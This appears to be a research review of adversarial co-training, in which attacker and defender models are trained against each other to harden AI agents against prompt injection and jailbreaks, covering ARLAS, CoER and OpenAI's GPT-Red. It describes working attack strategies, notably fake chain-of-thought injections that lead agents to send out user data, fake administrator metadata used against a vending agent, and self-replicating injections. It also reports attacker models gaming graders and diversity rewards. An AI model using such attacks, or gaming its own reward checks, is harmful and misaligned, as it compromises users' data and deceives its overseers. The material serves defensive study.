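In round 1 the agent learns to resist attack strategy A. The attacker stops earning rewards from A and switches to strategy B, which the agent learns to resist in round 2. But round 2 contains no examples of A, and the agent uses the same weights to respond to both strategies. The update can therefore undo part of what the agent learned in round 1, and the attacker then returns to A.

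A developer who tested only the strategy from the latest round would see an ASR of 5% every time. An attacker free to choose would succeed 40% of the time. (An agent can forget in the same way when a developer retrains it for an unrelated product update.)

Wang and colleagues describe this cycle and guard against it by saving a copy of the attacker after each round and drawing the agent's opponent at random from all the copies. In the example, the agent would meet both A and B from round 2 onwards, and would lose reward if it forgot either. The attacker trains only against the newest agent, because a trick that beats only old versions is of no use. The drawback of drawing evenly from all copies is that the agent meets the newest attacker less often as rounds pass, in only one run out of 15 by round 15.

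Developers can also store the attacks themselves. Yu, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *DACE*, a co-training method for chatbots, keep every successful jailbreak with a count of its successes, $s$, and failures, $f$. They estimate its current chance of success as

$$\hat{p} = \frac{1 + s}{2 + s + f}$$

A new attack has one success and no failures, so its estimated success rate is 2/3. Each round begins by multiplying both counts by 0.9, so that older results count for less. The method then picks attacks to replay partly at random, favouring those with high estimates or little recent evidence. If the defender resists the new attack in the next round, the estimate falls to 0.49 and the attack stays in the pool. If the defender resists it again a round later, the estimate falls to 0.38, below the threshold of 0.45, and the method discards the attack. One lucky refusal therefore doesn't remove a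 dangerous attack. When Yu and colleagues tested defenders against attackers from earlier rounds, no attacker succeeded more than 1.88% of the time.

Their formal definition of forgetting is less convincing:

$$F(t_0, t) = \mathbb{E}_{x \in H_{t_0}}\big[\text{ASR}_t(x) - \text{ASR}_{t_0}(x)\big]$$

$H_{t_0}$ is the set of attacks that succeeded at time $t_0$, and a positive $F$ means that the defender has since become more vulnerable to them. $F$ would miss the cycle in the table. Strategy A succeeded 60% of the time at the start and 40% after round 2, so $F$ would be about −20 percentage points, even though the agent had reduced A's success rate to 5% in between. Comparing the agent with its best earlier result would show a rise of 35 points.

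### Zero-sum and general-sum games

The rewards determine what each side practises. Liu and colleagues set up a zero-sum game, in which one side's gain is exactly the other's loss:

$$\min_{\pi_A} \max_{\pi_D} \; \mathbb{E}\big[r(y_A, y_D)\big]$$

The attacker $\pi_A$ writes a prompt $y_A$, the defender $\pi_D$ writes a response $y_D$, and a reward model gives the pair a score $r$ between −1 and 1. Unsafe responses score below zero, and a plain refusal scores zero.

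This form guarantees that the defender answers every prompt safely if training reaches a Nash equilibrium, where neither side can do better by changing its behaviour alone. If some prompt still drew an unsafe response, the attacker would use it and push the average score below zero. The defender could then do better by refusing everything, so the two sides would not be at equilibrium.

In practice, training may never reach an equilibrium, and "safely" means only that the reward model scores the response as safe. The argument also assumes that refusal is an acceptable fallback, which it isn't for an agent with a task to finish.

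Paulus and colleagues object to zero-sum rewards because the attacker can win by making the defender write gibberish, which is neither a helpful answer nor a good refusal. The defender then gets little practice against realistic attacks. They instead reward the attacker only for making the defender treat a harmful request as harmless, or the reverse. This makes the game general-sum, meaning the two rewards don't have to cancel out. With the email agent, an attacker in a zero-sum game could likewise earn its reward by ruining the summary and never learn to steal the tax documents.

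They also object to using one model for both roles, arguing that a model able to write harmful attacks when prompted is already unsafe as a defender. One version of their method was close to Liu and colleagues' but used separate models and general-sum rewards. On Qwen2.5-7B, it lowered the success rate of WildJailbreak attacks to 22.3%, compared with 41.1% for the single-model method. On HarmBench, another set of jailbreaks, the rates were much closer, at 14.9% and 16.8% respectively.

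### Co-training a web agent: ARLAS

Wang and colleagues, most of them at Google, applied co-training to agents in a method called ARLAS. The agent carries out simulated web tasks from the BrowserGym collection, and its prompt includes invented private details such as a password. At each step, the attacker reads the page and writes an injection, ordinary software inserts it at a random line, and the agent chooses its next action. The run ends when the agent leaks a private detail, completes or fails the task, or uses up its five steps.

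| Outcome | Attacker's reward | Agent's reward |
|---|---|---|
| The agent leaks private information | +1 | −1 |
| The agent completes the task without a leak | −1 | +1 |
| The agent fails the task without a leak | −1 | −1 |

This game is general-sum, although Wang and colleagues call it zero-sum, since both sides lose when the task simply fails. That is probably an advantage, because the attacker gains nothing from just making the task fail.

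The small attacker and agent were at first too weak to learn efficiently by trial and error, so Wang and colleagues had larger models play 10,000 runs and trained the small models to imitate the side that won. They then used reinforcement learning, with 16 runs on each of 128 tasks per round.

After 15 rounds, the models were tested on unseen tasks. The final attacker succeeded in 55% of runs against the original Gemma 3 12B and 37% against the trained agent. Before training, the attacker had succeeded in 9% of runs against the original model, so it improved much more than the agent did. The agent's benign utility rose from 38% to 56%, although an agent trained on the tasks without any attacker reached 59%.

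A separate comparison gives a better idea of what co-training contributed. All the agents in it faced the final ARLAS attacker:

| Training | ASR |
|---|---|
| None | 55% |
| Tasks only, no attacks | 48% |
| Co-training against the latest attacker only | 41% |
| Attacks written and refined by frozen models | 39% |
| ARLAS, with all past attackers | 34% |

Co-training without the population did no better than training against frozen attackers. ARLAS, which uses the population, led by five points, but each of the two results had a standard error of about two points, and only the ARLAS agent had trained against earlier versions of the test attacker. ARLAS still led on average across all the attackers in the comparison, at 12% compared with 15%.

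Little of the improvement carried over to AgentDojo, where the tasks and attacks were unfamiliar. The attack success rate fell from 6.3% to 5.4% on Gemma and from 1.6% to 1.4% on Qwen3 14B. The low starting rates left little room for improvement, perhaps partly because the models weren't very capable. Gemma completed only about a quarter of the tasks. On BrowserGym, the final attacker succeeded more often against the trained Qwen agent (17%) than against the original model (12%).

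Wang and colleagues also found that the attacks became more varied during training. But they measured the combined output of all the attackers trained up to that point, which can become more varied even if each attacker keeps producing similar attacks.

### Attacks that change during the task: CoER

Other projects have extended co-training in different directions. OpenAI used self-play to train GPT-Red, *CoDeL* (2026) uses tree search to find injections, and *AgentSafeEvo* (2026) trains its attacker to construct whole tasks. *CoER* (Zhang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) focuses on attackers that revise their injections while the agent is working.

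Whenever the agent reads a tool result that the attacker can edit, the attacker sees the agent's visible messages and tool calls, but not its private reasoning. The attacker also sees its own earlier injections and a note that its goal is still unmet. In one shopping task, the agent ignored the first injection and decided to search more widely. The next injection claimed that the search results were incomplete and that seeing the full catalogue required a verification step that served the attacker's goal.

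With up to three injections per task, the attacker succeeded against the original agent 38.8% of the time when given this record, 36.0% when given the record of a different task, and 29.6% when given none. Much of the benefit may therefore come from the accompanying instruction to try a completely different approach, and a smaller part from the agent's actual reactions.

The attacker and agent both start as copies of Qwen3.5-9B, and training has three stages. In the first, two stronger models attack the original agent, and the attacker learns to imitate 3,995 of their successful runs.

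In the second, both sides learn by proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a form of reinforcement learning in which a second network predicts the final reward and each action counts as good or bad relative to that prediction. The rewards are:

| Outcome | Attacker's reward | Agent's reward |
|---|---|---|
| The agent carries out the attack, with or without finishing the task | 1 | −1 |
| The agent resists and finishes the task | 0.05 | 1 |
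| The agent resists but fails the task | 0.05 | −0.2 |

The attacker earns the 0.05 only if all its injections are in the right format. If $U$ is the share of runs in which the agent finishes the task safely and $A$ is the ASR, the remaining share is $1 - U - A$, and the agent's average reward is

$$U - A - 0.2(1 - U - A) = 1.2U - 0.8A - 0.2$$

An agent that does nothing averages a reward of −0.2, which is worse than the original agent's average before training, about −0.06 with $U$ at 39.6% and $A$ at 41.3%. Unlike He and colleagues' scheme, these rewards also penalise abandoning the summary much less than forwarding the tax documents.

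Zhang and colleagues keep past versions of both the attacker and the agent. They pair the newest agent with the newest attacker in 40% of attacked runs. Another 25% use a past attacker, 25% use a past agent, and the last 10% use fixed attack templates. Past agents give the attacker a wider range of behaviour to respond to.

In the third stage, the saved attackers attack two stronger "teacher" models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. Programs check which runs the teachers finished safely, and the co-trained agent learns to copy those runs. The final set has 5,760 demonstrations, including 853 in which the agent never reached an injection.

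Zhang and colleagues tested each agent on 168 attacks from fixed templates and on 1,187 cases with a frozen, co-trained attacker that could still revise its injections during the task. They repeated the tests three times, but trained the full pipeline only once.

| Agent | ASR, fixed templates | ASR, adaptive attacks | Tasks finished safely under adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original Qwen3.5-9B | 13.1% | 41.3% | 39.6% |
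| PPO on fixed templates | 5.0% | 31.0% | 46.7% |
| Co-training, latest opponents only | 4.6% | 28.1% | 52.9% |
| Co-training with past opponents | 4.4% | 25.8% | 54.8% |
| The same, then fine-tuned on teachers | 0.4% | 0.2% | 76.2% |

Training an agent on fixed templates cut successful template attacks by over 60% but successful adaptive attacks by only a quarter. A developer who tested with templates alone would have seen almost no difference between that agent and the co-trained ones.

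### How much of the gain belongs to co-training?

Co-training lowered adaptive ASR by only about five points more than the fixed templates did, and roughly half of that came from adding past opponents. In another test of agents that had not yet copied the teachers, adding past attackers alone, as in ARLAS, lowered ASR from 28.5% to 28.0%. Adding past agents alone lowered it to 27.6%, and adding both lowered it to 26.4%. Each version was trained only once, so these differences could be chance.

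Training against past opponents had a clearer effect on the attacker. Among runs that reached an injection, the attacker succeeded against the original agent 57.4% of the time when neither side trained against past opponents, 58.2% when only the agent did, 63.1% when only the attacker did, and 65.7% when both did.

By far the largest fall, from 25.8% to 0.2%, came from copying the teachers. But that stage also used the co-trained attackers, so Zhang and colleagues separated the two contributions. They fine-tuned both the original and the co-trained agent on equal numbers of demonstrations, which the teachers had produced under either fixed attacks or attacks from the co-trained attackers. The adaptive ASRs were:

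| Starting agent | Demonstrations under fixed attacks | Demonstrations under co-trained attackers |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 15.0% | 6.0% |
| Co-trained | 9.0% | 0.25% |

The top-left agent was trained without co-training, yet its ASR of 15.0% was well below the 25.8% that co-training achieved without teachers. It had good models to copy, since GLM-5.2 had an ASR of 0.4% and DeepSeek V4 Pro 5.1% under the same adaptive attacks. Adding co-training reduced the agent's ASR from 15.0% to 0.25%, mostly by using the attackers to produce better demonstrations. However, a company training the most capable model available would have no stronger teacher to copy.

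Paulus and colleagues found a similar pattern with chatbots. They trained one defender against an attacker that learned to format its attacks correctly but never to make them more successful. On Qwen2.5-7B, this reduced the success of HarmBench attacks from 31.6% to 5.1%. Training against a second attacker, which did learn to make its attacks more successful, reduced it only slightly further, to 4.7%. The second attacker made more difference on WildJailbreak, where success fell from 69.6% to 16.6% with the first attacker and to 8.5% with the second. Most of the gain came from training on freshly written attacks, even when the attacker wasn't getting better at breaking the defender.

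### What can a test attacker from the same family show?

A low ASR against the co-trained attacker can mean that the agent is strong or that the attacker has become weak. The attacker became weak in *MAGIC* (Yu and colleagues, 2026), a chatbot method that freezes each side while the other trains. On four models it had not trained against, the attacker succeeded 33.5% of the time on average before training and 14.3% after 300 steps of co-training. Its failures against its own partner were therefore weak evidence that the partner's defences were strong.

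*Learning to Attack and Defend* (2026) describes how to reduce this risk by first training the attacker on a graded series of tasks so that the defender doesn't dominate. But even a rising attack success rate can be misleading. Over three rounds in *CHASE* (2026), the attacker's average success rate rose from 51% to 76%, but the successful attacks became much less convincing, with their rating falling from 4.79 to 2.38 on a five-point scale.

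The CoER attacker did get stronger, as its results against the original agent show. But it started from the same model as the agent and trained by attacking versions of that agent, so it may have specialised in attacking that agent. It succeeded only 0.8% of the time against GPT-5.4, which took no part in the training. GPT-5.4 may be much harder to attack, but the result leaves open whether the attacker's tricks work on models outside its own family.

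Two further tests of the final agent have the same limitation. When Zhang and colleagues gave four saved attackers two attempts each, the share of cases in which at least one attempt succeeded rose from 0.25% to 5.0%. They also froze the agent and trained an attacker against it for longer, but the attacker's success rate never exceeded 0.6%. The rate started at about 0.4%, so the attacker had very few successes to learn from. An attacker with a different starting point might have succeeded more often.

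The most informative test used GPT-5.4 as the attacker, on 949 combinations of user task and attack goal from AgentLAB, a benchmark of long attacks on agents. If the first injection failed, GPT-5.4 could revise it once. Its attack success rate was 37.4% against the original agent, 15.8% after co-training and 14.1% after the last stage, copying the teachers. That stage had nearly eliminated successful attacks by the related attacker, but it lowered GPT-5.4's success rate by less than two percentage points. It also raised the share of tasks the agent finished safely from 70.4% to 77.1%.

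AgentLAB's goals and rules also differ from those of the main test, so the attacker's family may not explain the whole gap. Still, 14.1% is probably a better estimate than 0.2% of how often an unfamiliar attacker would succeed. Co-training looks more valuable on AgentLAB, because nearly all of the improvement came before the agent copied the teachers. But Zhang and colleagues did not run this test on the agent trained only on fixed templates, and that agent might have achieved much of the same reduction.

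## What happened when OpenAI trained an attacker at production scale?

In July 2026, OpenAI described an attacker model called GPT-Red. The company trained it by self-play, with roughly as much computing power as it uses for reinforcement learning on a recent GPT-5 model. It then trained GPT-5.6, a new family of commercial models, on GPT-Red's attacks. ARLAS and CoER had tested co-training on open models of 9 to 14 billion parameters, so GPT-Red is the best public evidence of what the method does for a leading company's agents.

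Wallace and colleagues built GPT-Red because people, prompted models and real incidents supply a limited number of attacks, and a model trained on them soon overfits to their patterns. GPT-Red started as a copy of GPT-5.5, OpenAI's best model at the time. The researchers mixed some ordinary tasks into its training so that it would still follow instructions. An operator can steer it towards a given attack strategy with a few examples.

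### Turning ordinary tasks into attack environments

GPT-Red needed a very large number of realistic situations to attack, so OpenAI adapted the tasks it already used to teach its models to browse, write code and call tools. The training software pauses the defender at a tool call and lets the attacker rewrite a designated part of the result before the defender reads it. For the email agent, that part would be the body of one message. The defender still has to finish the original task, and the attacks cover the kinds of work the model is already learning.

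In browsing tasks, the attacker edits the text of one website. In tasks with connected services such as Gmail or Google Calendar, it edits an email or an event description. It can also replace the output of a function that an outside developer has defined. In coding tasks, it can change some local files before the defender opens them. Its goals include stealing simulated private data, running untrusted code and deleting a directory.

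For tasks that involve screenshots or scanned documents, GPT-Red gets an image generator and has to submit a picture, such as a coffee shop receipt with the attacker's web address printed on it. If the picture replaces a document the user needs, it must keep the facts in that document so that the defender can still do the task.

OpenAI also trained GPT-Red on jailbreaks and on direct injections, which are placed in a user's or developer's message to override a higher-ranking instruction. The direct-injection training used an expanded version of the IH-Challenge tasks.

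An attacker rewarded for success will cheat if it can, for example by altering parts of a search tool that no outsider could change. Programs and language models therefore check every submission, and an invalid attack earns no reward. The checks may require a fake tool response to match the format of a real one or stay under a certain length. In jailbreak tasks, they also reject any message that already contains the forbidden material and only asks for a translation. Wallace and colleagues inspected attacks and judged the checks highly effective, but inspection is weaker evidence than a measured error rate.

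Some attacks that pass the checks are still useless. In one direct-injection task, the system prompt banned Unicode symbols, and an attacker model asked for a reply in Chinese. The grading program counted the Chinese characters as a violation and rewarded the attacker. Wallace and colleagues say their attackers often exploit such ambiguities. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes a later version of these tasks with tighter grading.

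### Testing drafts on the defender

GPT-Red can try out an injection before committing to it. It saves a draft to a file, then passes the file's path to a tool called `defender_model`. The tool inserts the injection where it is meant to appear, runs the defender from that point and returns the results. These can include a full record of the run, comments from judge models, and the probability the defender gave to each token it wrote. GPT-Red edits the file and tries again until it judges the draft good enough or runs out of time.

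Few real attackers see this much detail. They can try an injection on a public product, but they usually can't read the probabilities behind a failed attempt. The extra detail probably helps training, because it can show which of two failed drafts came closer to working when both would earn a reward of 0.

To measure the benefit of revising attacks, Wallace and colleagues used a prompted model as the attacker on IH-Challenge. With the same number of tries, an attacker that revised its draft after each result broke more tasks than one that made separate attempts, and the gap widened with more tries.

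GPT-Red also learned to write programs to run its tests. In one task, the defender had to report the first European car brand in a message. GPT-Red labelled the first brand as stray database text and the second as the real message, wrote five versions of this trick, and ran each five times. Four versions fooled the defender every time, and the other fooled it once. In another task, GPT-Red worked out a secret PIN by repeatedly narrowing the range of possible numbers.

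### The self-play loop

Each round of training has seven steps, shown here for the email agent:

1. The training software picks an environment, which consists of a conversation, a set of files and one of several defenders.
2. It picks a place for the attack and a goal, such as making the agent forward the tax documents. It gives GPT-Red the information it needs, such as the user's latest message.
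3. GPT-Red tests drafts on the defender and submits one injection. The software discards the test runs.
4. The software checks that the attack and the environment are valid. An invalid attack earns a reward of 0.
5. The software inserts the injection into the email and restarts the defender from that point.
6. A verifier scores both sides. GPT-Red earns its reward if the agent forwards the documents, and the defender earns one if it resists and finishes the summary.
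7. Reinforcement learning updates both models.

Wallace and colleagues studied this loop in smaller experiments on IH-Challenge, with a smaller GPT-5 model as the defender. The attacker's success rate rose when it found a new trick and fell when the defender learned to resist it. The attacker began with crude attempts to override the system prompt and later found more elaborate strategies. Later versions of the attacker were more successful than earlier ones against nearly every saved version of the defender, so the attacker was improving overall rather than cycling through the same strategies.

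In the same experiments, defenders co-trained with an attacker through self-play improved faster and ended up more robust than defenders trained against a frozen, prompted attacker, whether or not that attacker could test its drafts. This is clearer evidence for co-training than the ARLAS results, which showed only a small lead over frozen attackers. But the comparison measured only direct injections, and an agent reading email faces indirect ones.

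### One defender or several

When Wallace and colleagues trained an attacker against a single defender, the attacker often collapsed onto a narrow class of strategies, because once one trick worked reliably, it earned no extra reward for finding another. If the attacker faces several defenders that resist different attacks, no single trick works on all of them, so it has to probe each one for its particular weakness.

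OpenAI trained an early attacker against nine frozen defenders, then replayed the attacks the attacker had found for each model on the other eight. These attacks often failed to transfer, so the attacker had tailored them to their targets.

This test shows that the attacker used different attacks on different models. It shows less about how many strategies the attacker had for any one model, which a developer hardening a single product would want to know. It also doesn't show how many defenders are enough. Another of OpenAI's training runs used ten. Wallace and colleagues reported that the attacks from the finished GPT-Red, which trained against a range of OpenAI's models up to GPT-5.5, were very diverse even within a single environment, but they judged this by reading the attacks.

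Updating the defender also seems to matter. Attackers trained against fixed defenders did well mainly against the model they had trained against, and were more likely to end up using only one strategy.

### How strong was GPT-Red?

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a public competition in which people attacked agents. OpenAI built an internal copy of the competition, with scenarios and goals unlike those in GPT-Red's training, and used GPT-5.1 as the defender. OpenAI reported in its announcement that GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of the scenarios and the human attackers in 13%.

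Training accounts for only part of that gap. An ordinary GPT-5.5 that wrote a single attack without testing it did about as well as the humans. It did much better when it could test drafts on the defender, and GPT-Red did better still.

A second test better isolates the effect of the training. GPT-Red and GPT-5.5 used the same tools to attack a coding agent in ten data-theft scenarios that GPT-Red had not seen. They made similar progress on the easy scenarios, but GPT-5.5 then stalled while GPT-Red went on to break harder ones.

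OpenAI also tested GPT-Red on Vendy, an AI agent made by Andon Labs that runs a vending machine in OpenAI's office. Vendy chats with customers on Slack, sets prices and orders stock. GPT-Red received a description of the system and a close simulation to practise on. It had three goals: to cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50, to have Vendy order a new item worth over $100 and offer it for $0.50, and to cancel another customer's order. It achieved all three on the live machine, using a message with fake metadata that made it appear to come from a trusted administrator. An outside attacker would seldom have such a good simulation, though someone who bought the same product could perhaps build one.

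### The fake chain-of-thought attack

The most important strategy to come out of this work is the fake chain-of-thought attack. Before acting, a reasoning model writes out private reasoning, called a chain of thought, which becomes part of the text it works from. The attack exploits this by imitating that reasoning inside a message or a tool result.

In one case, GPT-Red wrote a malicious search result that began with realistic content and then shifted into a passage resembling the defender's own notes. The passage cited a fictitious policy, explained how it applied to the task, and gave the next step as running a command that would send out the user's data. The defender treated the passage as its own earlier thinking and ran the command. Most injections have to get the model to obey someone else, but this one presented the command as a decision the model had already made.

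The resulting attacks can look innocent. In one, a user asked for a PDF agenda for a children's flag-football camp, and the agent searched the web for drills. One search result contained what looked like the agent's own planning notes, including a reminder that the document must tell parents to wire their fees to a certain account. GPT-5.1 put the account number in the agenda, while GPT-5.6 identified the passage as an injection and ignored it.

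Another research group found the same class of attack at about the same time and explained it as role confusion, in which a model misidentifies who wrote a piece of text.

According to the announcement, these attacks succeeded more than 95% of the time against GPT-5.1 and less than 10% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol, the flagship of the new family. In the paper, the share of one set of direct injections that the model resisted rose similarly, from 5.2% to 95.9%.

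OpenAI had trained GPT-5.1 to rank instructions by their source, but the model still failed almost every time against a strategy that its training had not covered. The attack required only text in a place where attackers could already write, with no new tool or access. It was therefore already in $S$, the set of attacks in the min-max objective, but earlier searches had not found it.

### GPT-5.6's results by distance from training

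After training GPT-Red against GPT-5.6's predecessors, OpenAI used it to generate attacks for GPT-5.6's reinforcement learning. OpenAI had already used weaker attackers in the same way, starting with GPT-5.2 according to Wallace and colleagues, or GPT-5.3 according to OpenAI's announcement. GPT-5.1 predates the practice on either account, which makes it the clearest baseline.

| Test | Relation to training | Result for GPT-5.6 |
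|---|---|---|
| GPT-Red's direct injections | Same attacker, similar tasks | 0.05% ASR |
| GPT-Red in the replica competition | Same attacker, new scenarios | Under 4% ASR |
| Held-out attacks, datasets and domains | Stronger attacks or unfamiliar tasks | Resisted from just over 50% to 89% |
| Human attacks from the competition | Different attackers, static attacks | Resisted 100%, after correcting one grading error |

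TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) lists indirect results for each model in the family, with 3.77% for Sol, 3.32% for Terra and 2.94% for Luna. Terra and Luna are the two cheaper models. These figures count every query to the defender as an attempt.

The held-out tests come closest to measuring how a model handles attacks its training didn't anticipate. In one, OpenAI ran a set of GPT-Red's attacks several times against a defender and ranked them by how often they worked. It then trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half and tested it on the stronger half. This split shows whether training on weak attacks prepares a model for strong ones. A random split would have put near-copies of the training attacks in the test, at the same level of difficulty.

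OpenAI also held out one dataset from each broad type of task, such as web search or function calling, and all agentic coding tasks. GPT-Red had been trained to attack coding agents, but GPT-5.6 had not been trained to resist attacks in that setting.

Robustness was above 50% on all these tests and reached 89% on the best. GPT-5.6 therefore applied much of what it learned to attacks and tasks outside its training. But on the worst test, nearly half the runs still failed, compared with one in 2,000 on the direct injections.

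The attacks' unfamiliarity explains only part of that difference. The held-out sets contain attacks that had already succeeded against some model, and one set contains only the strongest. The figure of under 4% is lower partly because it counts every failed draft GPT-Red tried. Grading errors and ambiguous tasks also prevent any model from reaching 100% on some tests. The 50% figure therefore applies to selected, powerful attacks, and the rate for a typical unfamiliar attack could be much lower.

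The held-out tests are too easy in another respect, because GPT-Red wrote their attacks under the same rules about what an attacker can edit. The tests vary the task and the strength of the attack, but they can't include a strategy that GPT-Red never found. GPT-5.6 also resisted all of the human attacks, but people wrote those against earlier models and could not revise them for GPT-5.6. GPT-5.1's failure rate of about 95% against fake chains of thought may still be the most relevant number for an attack strategy that nobody has thought of.

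Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that GPT-Red had less training on images, on attacks that build up over several turns, and on jailbreaks. They also note that beating the human attackers doesn't mean GPT-Red is better in general, since people may come up with scenarios or whole classes of attack that it would not generate.

### Tests of GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 since

OpenAI's older tests used static attack sets, which can miss attacks that work. On one set, aimed at connected services such as email, the resistance score rose from 64.9% for GPT-5.1 to 100% for GPT-5.5, but GPT-Red still found working attacks against GPT-5.5. On a harder set for search and function calling, the score rose from 42.3% for GPT-5.1 to 69.7% for GPT-5.4 and 91.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

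The gains may also depend on how long the model thinks. Wallace and colleagues tested GPT-5.6 at roughly its high reasoning setting. In August, OpenAI released separate versions of Sol and Luna for ChatGPT and tested their safety at the lowest setting, which most users get. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (2026) rates them about equal to earlier fast models at resisting known prompt injections. The comparison shows no sign of the large improvement in the July results, but the earlier models may already have scored well, so it doesn't prove that the new training failed to help.

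GPT-6 Astra followed in September, after further training with the GPT-Red approach. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra resisted 99.79% of attacks on the indirect test where Sol had resisted 96.23%. The attack success rate therefore fell by a factor of 18, from 3.77% to 0.21%.

Gray Swan measured a smaller improvement. It tested both models on 1,810 attacks selected from its public arenas, covering coding, computer use and other tools. With 15 attempts per scenario, the estimated ASR was 27.0% for Sol and 8.5% for Astra, about a threefold drop.

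The two tests count differently, so some of the disagreement is arithmetic. If every attempt were independent, OpenAI's rates would imply a success rate over 15 attempts of

$$1 - (1 - 0.0377)^{15} \approx 44\%$$

for Sol and about 3% for Astra. That is still a fourteenfold improvement. The comparison is rough, since the attacks and tasks were different too. Even so, Astra's progress looks much greater against OpenAI's own attacker than against attacks from elsewhere. CoER's agent, too, did far better against a related attacker than against an unfamiliar one.

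OpenAI now uses a jailbreak test that addresses this problem. Half the prompts in its static jailbreak sets come from an attacker model that produced none of the training data. A separate multi-turn test used held-out attackers quite different from those used in training, and Astra improved on earlier models there as well.

### Is it a flywheel?

Wallace and colleagues describe their method as a flywheel for safety. A strong attacker makes the next model more robust, and that model then helps train a stronger attacker.

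The first half of this claim has good support. Each new GPT model since GPT-5.3 has resisted GPT-Red better than the one before, and the Gray Swan results also suggest improvement. How much of this improvement came from GPT-Red is less clear, because successive models differ in much besides their injection training. OpenAI also reports that the training left normal capabilities unaffected, which is at least plausible because the defenders were rewarded for finishing their tasks.

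GPT-Red has also continued to find new threats, including prompt injections that make an agent copy them into its own output, according to *OpenAI's GPT-Red Finds Self-Replicating Prompt Injections* (Cross, 2026). In one example, an agent replying to an email appended the full original message, so the reply carried the injection to the next reader. OpenAI saw this only in simulation, and only with one agent at a time. OpenAI has since made self-reproduction an explicit goal in GPT-Red's training.

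The second half of the claim is less certain, because successful attacks may become too rare for the attacker to learn from. At Astra's rate of 0.21%, about 98% of groups of eight injections would contain no successes. GPT-Red can reduce this problem by testing drafts and by also training against weaker defenders, but it has to rely more on these methods as the newest model improves. A good test would be to see whether an attacker trained against GPT-5.6 outperforms GPT-Red on models that neither has trained against.

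TechRepublic pointed out in August that the GPT-5.6 results came from OpenAI's own evaluations, and that only independent testing could show how well they transfer to other applications. The outside commentators Cross cites doubt that training alone will be enough, and want companies to limit which agents can send messages and change files.

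## Why can more successful attacks make worse training data?

Attack success rate (ASR) measures how often an attacker model breaks an agent, but not in how many different ways. Developers look for attackers with a higher ASR as agents become harder to break. In November 2026, He and colleagues tested whether the more successful attacker supplies better training data. It supplied worse data in three of their four comparisons, although most of the differences were small.

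### How the reward leads to mode collapse

Suppose an attacker model can use two strategies against the email agent. The completion attack, which makes it look as if the summary is already finished, works 60% of the time. Disguising the order as an item on the agent's to-do list works 50% of the time. An attacker that uses each strategy equally often gets an average reward of 0.55. It would get 0.60 by using only the completion attack, so reinforcement learning pushes it to drop the disguise.

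Even if both strategies worked 60% of the time, the reward would not favor keeping both, because every mixture of the two would earn 0.60 on average. The rarer strategy can then disappear by chance. A few unlucky failures make the attacker less likely to try it, which leaves fewer chances for it to succeed and become more common again. A strategy the attacker has never tried earns nothing until the attacker happens to write it and it works.

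The defender needs examples of attacks that still work on the agent. An agent trained only on completion attacks may still fall for the disguise half the time, so it would probably learn more from a hundred examples of the disguise than from another thousand completion attacks. The search stopped producing such examples even though the rules allowed them.

Co-training the attacker with the defender makes this less likely, as does attacking several defenders at once. But many methods train the attacker against one frozen agent, so a trick that works keeps working until training ends.

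Even a strong general attacker can miss many attacks that would work. *AUTOPI* (Damianakis and Psounis, 2026) cites a Google DeepMind test in which Gemini 3.8 Flash withstood an adaptive attacker in 60% of scenarios, with the attacker allowed 150 attempts at each. When the attacker had to use one technique, which imitates the structure of a conversation, the model withstood it in only 36%, presumably because the unrestricted attacker had been using attempts on less effective techniques.

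### Why diversity bonuses reward rephrasing

The obvious remedy is to reward the attacker for variety as well as success. Beutel, Xiao and colleagues (2024) tried this at OpenAI with jailbreaks against GPT-4 Turbo, in *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning*. An attacker rewarded only for success, apart from a length penalty, succeeded 96% of the time, but its attacks were nearly identical, scoring 0.05 on a measure of stylistic diversity. A model only prompted to write attacks scored 0.67 for diversity but succeeded 1% of the time.

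Their own attacker wrote several attacks in a row for the same goal and received more reward for attacks that differed from the earlier ones. They compared attacks by their embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning, after removing the part that described the attacker's goal. This attacker succeeded 79% of the time and scored 0.48 for style.

It also needed the length penalty, because adding arbitrary text was an easy way to look different. Another method rewarded attacks for differing from those in earlier batches. It did better on the diversity measures than plain reinforcement learning, but Beutel and colleagues found its attacks fairly uniform when they read them. *DiveR-CT* (2024) describes a related weakness in such rewards, which encourage variety early in training and then lose their effect.

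Embeddings fail here because they mostly capture the subject and wording of a text. If one injection contains a false report that a summary is finished and another contains a false report that a flight is booked, their embeddings may be far apart even though the trick is the same. Names, account numbers and email addresses can cause much of the difference.

Damianakis and Psounis (2026), in *SoK*, used embeddings to sort 4,663 attack templates from public benchmarks into clusters. They instructed the embedding model to represent how each attack was built, but templates from different benchmarks that used exactly the same techniques landed in the same cluster only 0.3% of the time, compared with 15% for random pairs. The clusters reflected each benchmark's habits of wording more than the techniques.

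An attacker can earn a diversity bonus without learning a new strategy, as RL-Hammer did when it put irrelevant questions in front of the same attack. Rephrasing can also earn PISmith's entropy bonus. That bonus shrinks to a small value once the average success rate passes a threshold, so it encourages exploration least when the attacker has just found something that works.

### The PIPETTE comparison

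He and colleagues measured how useful these attackers are to a defender. They ran RL-Hammer and PISmith on 560 pairs of a user task and an attacker's goal from AgentDyn, a benchmark with shopping, GitHub and daily-life tasks. They trained each attacker for 250 steps against a frozen agent and saved every injection that worked.

On Qwen3-4B, PISmith broke 68.75% of the pairs at least once and produced 7,132 successful injections, while RL-Hammer broke 33.39% and produced 4,282. The gap was smaller on Llama-3.1-8B, where PISmith broke 27.32% of the pairs and produced 1,783 successful injections, and RL-Hammer broke 25.18% and produced 1,671.

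The researchers then trained fresh copies of each agent on each set of injections, using reinforcement learning or supervised fine-tuning. They tested the trained agents on 40 pairs from AgentDojo with three attacks not used in training. One was ChatInject, a static attack that imitates chat formatting. The other two, TAP and an evolutionary search, revised their injections up to about 250 times per pair. The worst-case ASR is the highest attack success rate among the three.

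| Agent and training method | Worst-case ASR, RL-Hammer data | Worst-case ASR, PISmith data | Benign utility, RL-Hammer data | Benign utility, PISmith data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, reinforcement learning | 27.5% | 47.5% | 54.64% | 60.82% |
| Qwen3-4B, fine-tuning | 15.0% | 12.5% | 49.48% | 53.61% |
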